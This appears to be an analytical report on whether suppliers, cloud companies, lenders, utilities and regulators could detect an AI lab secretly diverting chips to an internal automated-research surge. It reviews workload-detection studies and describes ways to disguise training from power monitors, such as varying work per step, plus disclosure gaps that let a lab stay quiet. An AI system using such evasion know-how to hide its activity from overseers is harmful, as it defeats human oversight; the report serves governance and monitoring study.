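SpaceX told American regulators in June that it could easily rent the chips to somebody else or use them for its own models. Only renting them out again would replace the income. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX is building data centres that will last for years. SpaceX's ability to pay for its own surge therefore depends partly on whether a competitor keeps renting its chips.

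## What suppliers, lenders and utilities would learn

Outsiders usually look for a lab suddenly buying a lot of hardware, but a surge that ran on existing chips and cash would involve no such purchases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that an intelligence explosion inside one company might therefore give outsiders no warning. Anyone can test a model once the lab sells access to it, but a lab could keep its best models for its own researchers. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

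In the worked example, AI raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3 times to 9 times, so what was a year's progress takes six months (9^0.5 = 3). METR estimated about the same speed-up for Anthropic in October 2026. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic gave METR access and warned its investors. Nobody has reported that a supplier, lender or utility noticed first.

Others argue that labs depend on outside companies for chips, money and electricity, which gives those companies some influence over what the labs do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies could keep records of a lab's computing, check what kind of work it is doing and cut off its access. Whether they could do this during a surge depends partly on what they can see when the lab requests no additional resources.

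### Cloud companies and chip sellers

A cloud company's billing records show which chips a lab rents and for how long, and the lab can hardly falsify them. Cloud companies also track power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some track how busy each chip and its memory are, but they normally can't inspect the lab's code or data. Amazon would know that Anthropic's chips were busy, but not whether a person or a copy of Claude had designed the experiments running on them.

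Traffic in and out of the data centre is probably the best clue that a lab has moved chips from customers to research. Chips serving customers constantly receive requests and send back answers, while a training run exchanges little data with anything outside its cluster. Most traffic from AI researchers working on the lab's experiments would also stay inside the lab's systems. If Anthropic moved half its serving chips at an Amazon site to research, Amazon could see outside traffic fall while the chips stayed busy.

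But Amazon would see only its own share of Anthropic's work. Anthropic can shift work between suppliers, so a drop in customer traffic at Amazon might mean only that the traffic had moved to Google. Amazon would have a clearer view of demand for the Claude models it sells to its own customers. If Anthropic rationed its direct service, some of the people it turned away would probably try Amazon's version, and Amazon would see demand jump.

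Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute needs and how its business runs. Forlini reports that, according to the prospectus, this insight "could inform their competitive strategies". Independent evidence supports the warning.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined internal documents from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and from Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies information about the labs' finances, customer usage, development methods and infrastructure needs. The terms varied, but some partners could place engineers inside each other's companies, and at least one cloud company got advance notice of important decisions. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier, and the companies have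 renegotiated a lot since. Still, a cloud company that also invests in a lab may learn more from meetings and shared plans than from measuring the lab's compute use.

A request for more capacity shows how much the lab wants, which type of chip, where and by when. The most telling detail is probably how much extra the lab will pay to get the chips sooner. A supplier would also learn something if a lab that had always planned its capacity for serving customers suddenly wanted chips connected for large training runs.

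Chip sellers see less because their orders come mostly from cloud companies, though they have some idea who the end users are. Nvidia told its investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, and Epoch AI thinks this was almost certainly OpenAI. Nvidia has no routine way of learning what its chips are used for once they are running, and a surge on installed chips would not change its orders.

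### Telling training from serving

Researchers have tried to infer what a set of chips is doing from its power and network data, mostly so that governments could one day check compliance with AI agreements.

| Source of the data | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip and network activity | 95% accuracy | AI jobs of ten model designs |
| Sensors built into the chip | 98.2% accuracy on average, 43% against the best disguise | Twenty kinds of disguise |
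| Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 930 five-second recordings |
| Similar probe, compared with a record of permitted work | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Power meter for a whole site | At least 96% of training runs detected | Simulated data |

The 95% figure is the least relevant to a surge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents it as accuracy at identifying training, but *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a different task, distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' work would probably be harder to classify.

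Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier sorted the chip's activity into training, running a model, and work unrelated to AI, and was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which never happens when a model is only answering questions. The four ways they tried to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69%. The hardest to detect mixed small updates into ordinary use of the model. The classifier detected it 48 to 88% of the time until they added a rule for spotting the update.

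*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that flags anything that looks different from a recording of a chip's permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but 100,000 chips with such monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would need a way to combine the readings.

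One meter can measure power for the whole site, so the chips don't each need a probe. During a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second. Serving users has no such shared rhythm because their requests arrive at random. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated these power patterns and found that five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

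An operator could hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version hid 73% of five-minute periods from the detector, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of runs. It also took 93% more compute to train a small model equally well. At that rate, hiding the rhythm would use nearly half of a lab's training compute, which a lab in a surge could hardly spare.

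In all these experiments, the data centre's operator is the party with something to hide. When a lab rents its chips, however, the operator is a cloud company, which could install the meters itself if its contracts allowed it. The technical obstacles would then be smaller than in the experiments, and the main obstacles would be legal and commercial, because customers expect confidentiality.

Detecting a surge is harder than detecting training, because labs train models all the time. Running AI researchers is the same kind of computation as serving customers, so a power meter might show no difference if a lab replaced one with the other. Many small experiments, each drawing power in its own rhythm, would also be harder to spot than one big run. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the normal site already has eight small training and fine-tuning runs in the background, and the detector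 looks for one dominant run on top of them.

Data from the network inside a server may not help either. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), both training and serving split a model across several chips, so their traffic can look alike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that would record random samples of everything going into and out of each chip. Those samples could show what code the lab ran, but no lab has a commercial reason to let a supplier collect them.

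### What a utility's meter shows

A utility knows how much electricity a site uses, though the account is usually in the name of the developer or cloud company. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that hourly electricity use in training resembles a steady industrial load, while electricity use in serving varies with customers' daily and weekly activity. A shift from serving to research should therefore flatten the site's daily demand curve.

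Suppose a site's chips use 100 megawatts at midday, 50 for research and 50 for customers, and customer use falls to 30 megawatts at night. The total then varies between 80 and 100 megawatts. If the lab moves half the serving chips to research, the total varies between 90 and 100. An engineer might notice that change, but the power used for cooling also varies with the weather, and a lab that already trains at night has already removed much of the daily variation.

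Moving chips from serving to training could also raise the site's peak power draw, bringing it closer to its limit. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of how many extra servers a data centre could safely install without exceeding its power limit. It could add about 21% more for serving, because those machines rarely reach peak power at the same time, but only 3% more for training.

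Hourly figures would not show the one-second rhythm of training. Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second, and at one reading a second their method found only a third of the runs. Grid operators may have their own reasons to measure that fast, since *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) treats fluctuations from AI sites as a potential problem for the wider grid. But they would be looking for threats to stability and would have no reason to ask whose experiments caused them.

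A utility learns much more from a request for a new connection, including the size and opening date of a future site. But the request comes years before the power is delivered, so it is better evidence of a lab's long-term plans than of anything its researchers did that month.

### What lenders and shareholders find out, and when

Lenders and large investors can ask for information as a condition of providing money. Under a confidentiality agreement, they may get unpublished forecasts and monthly figures. They mostly want to know whether the lab can pay, so a fall in sales would interest them sooner than a change in how it does research. If the lab asks for another loan, it has to explain what the money is for and which future revenue will repay it.

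Anthropic has also had to report to the public since its shares began trading in November. Under long-standing US Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a listed company publishes accounts after each of the first three quarters and a fuller, audited report after the year ends. Anthropic identifies itself as a "non-accelerated filer" in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives it 45 days to report after a quarter and 90 days after a year, the longest of the standard deadlines.

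If a surge began on January 1, 2027, the annual report due at the end of March would cover only 2026. The first accounts covering any of the surge would be due in mid-May, about two weeks before the peak in Davidson and Houlden's median run. Those accounts would list research costs separately from the cost of serving customers, so they would reveal a large shift of chips from customers to research in January. A shift in late March would barely affect those figures and might not become clear until August.

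Some information has to come out sooner. The annual report must discuss known trends likely to have a material effect on the company's results, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. If Anthropic knew in March that it was about to give up a large part of its sales, it would have to say so. It must also report certain events within four business days, such as signing a material contract outside the ordinary course of business or taking on a material debt or lease. Whether another computing contract counts as ordinary business for an AI lab is partly a matter of judgment, and companies can often black out sensitive terms.

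Neither reassigning chips nor a research breakthrough is on the list of events that a company must report. American law doesn't generally require a company to announce important news immediately, unless silence would make its other statements misleading. But a company that sells more shares can't withhold important information from the buyers. A lab that paid for a surge with existing cash could therefore stay quiet for longer than one that needed to raise money.

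The warnings in a prospectus are not much help in telling whether a surge has begun. Anthropic has already told investors that a dramatic acceleration may be near, and it would probably repeat this in later reports either way.

OpenAI isn't publicly traded and doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts. Google, Meta and SpaceX must publish them, but a parent company's totals can hide large changes inside its lab.

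### How much each sign should change an observer's mind

A sign is good evidence of a surge only if it is much more likely to occur during one than at other times. The calculation is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign in a surge ÷ chance of the sign without one)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a lab began a surge in the past three months. The percentages in the second and third columns of the table are illustrative guesses, since nobody has data on surges.

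| Sign within three months | Chance in a surge | Chance without one | Probability of a surge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another large computing order | 99% | 90% | 11% |
| Paying well above the usual price for chips available at once | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Missing a revenue target | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| Customer traffic at one cloud company halves in a month | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Customer traffic at all its cloud companies halves in a month | 20% | 1% | 69% |

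A new order is almost no evidence of a surge, because labs place orders constantly. Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX alone between May and October 2026. Large orders are also normal, since a lab whose computing power grows fourfold a year adds about 41% every three months. If there is a 90% chance of a big order in a quarter without a surge, seeing one raises the odds of a surge by at most 11%, even if every surge produces one. An order far above the lab's usual growth would be better evidence.

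Urgent purchases, like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, are only slightly more informative, because fast-growing sales are enough to explain them.

A company can also miss a revenue target for ordinary reasons. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's third-quarter sales growth to stronger competition, models that customers disliked, and concerns about how long the company kept their data. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. None of these explanations involves taking chips from customers. Anthropic published its prospectus 26 days after the quarter ended, without full third-quarter accounts, and some people accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz thinks it hadn't had time to prepare them, so a missing number is weak evidence too.

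A sudden fall in customer traffic is the strongest sign in the table, but a single cloud company would often misread it. Customers might have moved to another supplier's chips, or there might have been an outage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could rule out some of these explanations by pooling their data, but they are competitors. The lab's customers would also notice shortages, though a rush of demand would look much the same to them.

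The signs aren't independent, so multiplying their strengths together would overstate the evidence. A lab that stops serving half its customers will probably also miss its revenue target, so the missed target adds little new evidence.

The table also supports part of the argument by Stix and colleagues. In these numbers, four out of five surges involve no sudden cut in service, because the lab can give its researchers new chips instead. An outsider who checks all the cloud companies and finds no such cut therefore learns very little, since the probability of a surge falls only from 10% to about 8%.

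### Who could refuse or set conditions

The cloud companies are the best informed and the best placed to act. They can close a customer's account with tools they use every day. Contracts limit when they may do this, though SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic at short notice.

Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and would profit if a surge succeeded, but they also compete with it. If they noticed that Anthropic's research had suddenly become much faster, they might copy the research instead of trying to slow it down. The Federal Trade Commission found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, but that alone would not entitle them to stop an experiment.

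A government could obtain a cloud company's records without the company's voluntary cooperation. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that these companies already hand over information in response to enforceable legal demands. But officials would first need a reason to ask, and they might not have one if a surge produced no obvious signs.

Chip sellers and lenders can refuse new business, delay it or attach terms to it, but they have little control over chips already running or money the lab has already received. A lender could require regular reports on how a lab uses its computing power. The conditions reported so far concern revenue, equipment and repayment, which affect whether the lender gets its money back. These conditions would restrain a surge only if it threatened one of those things.

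Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could do even less. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Non-voting shareholders are mainly business partners. Investors who disliked a surge could sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing shares. But the company already has enough cash for a long time.

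Utilities can set conditions on new sites, such as upfront payment or the right to cut supply when the grid is under strain. But an existing customer that pays its bills can generally keep using the power it has contracted for. Utilities lack the expertise to judge what the customer's chips are computing and, in most cases, the authority to object to it.

The lab's dependence on suppliers, lenders and utilities gives them influence mainly when it wants to expand. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could use this dependence by offering a lab energy and better security in exchange for information about its internal models. A lab with enough power for the next year would have little reason to accept during a surge. New power takes so long to arrive that a government would have to make the offer while the lab was still planning its next sites.
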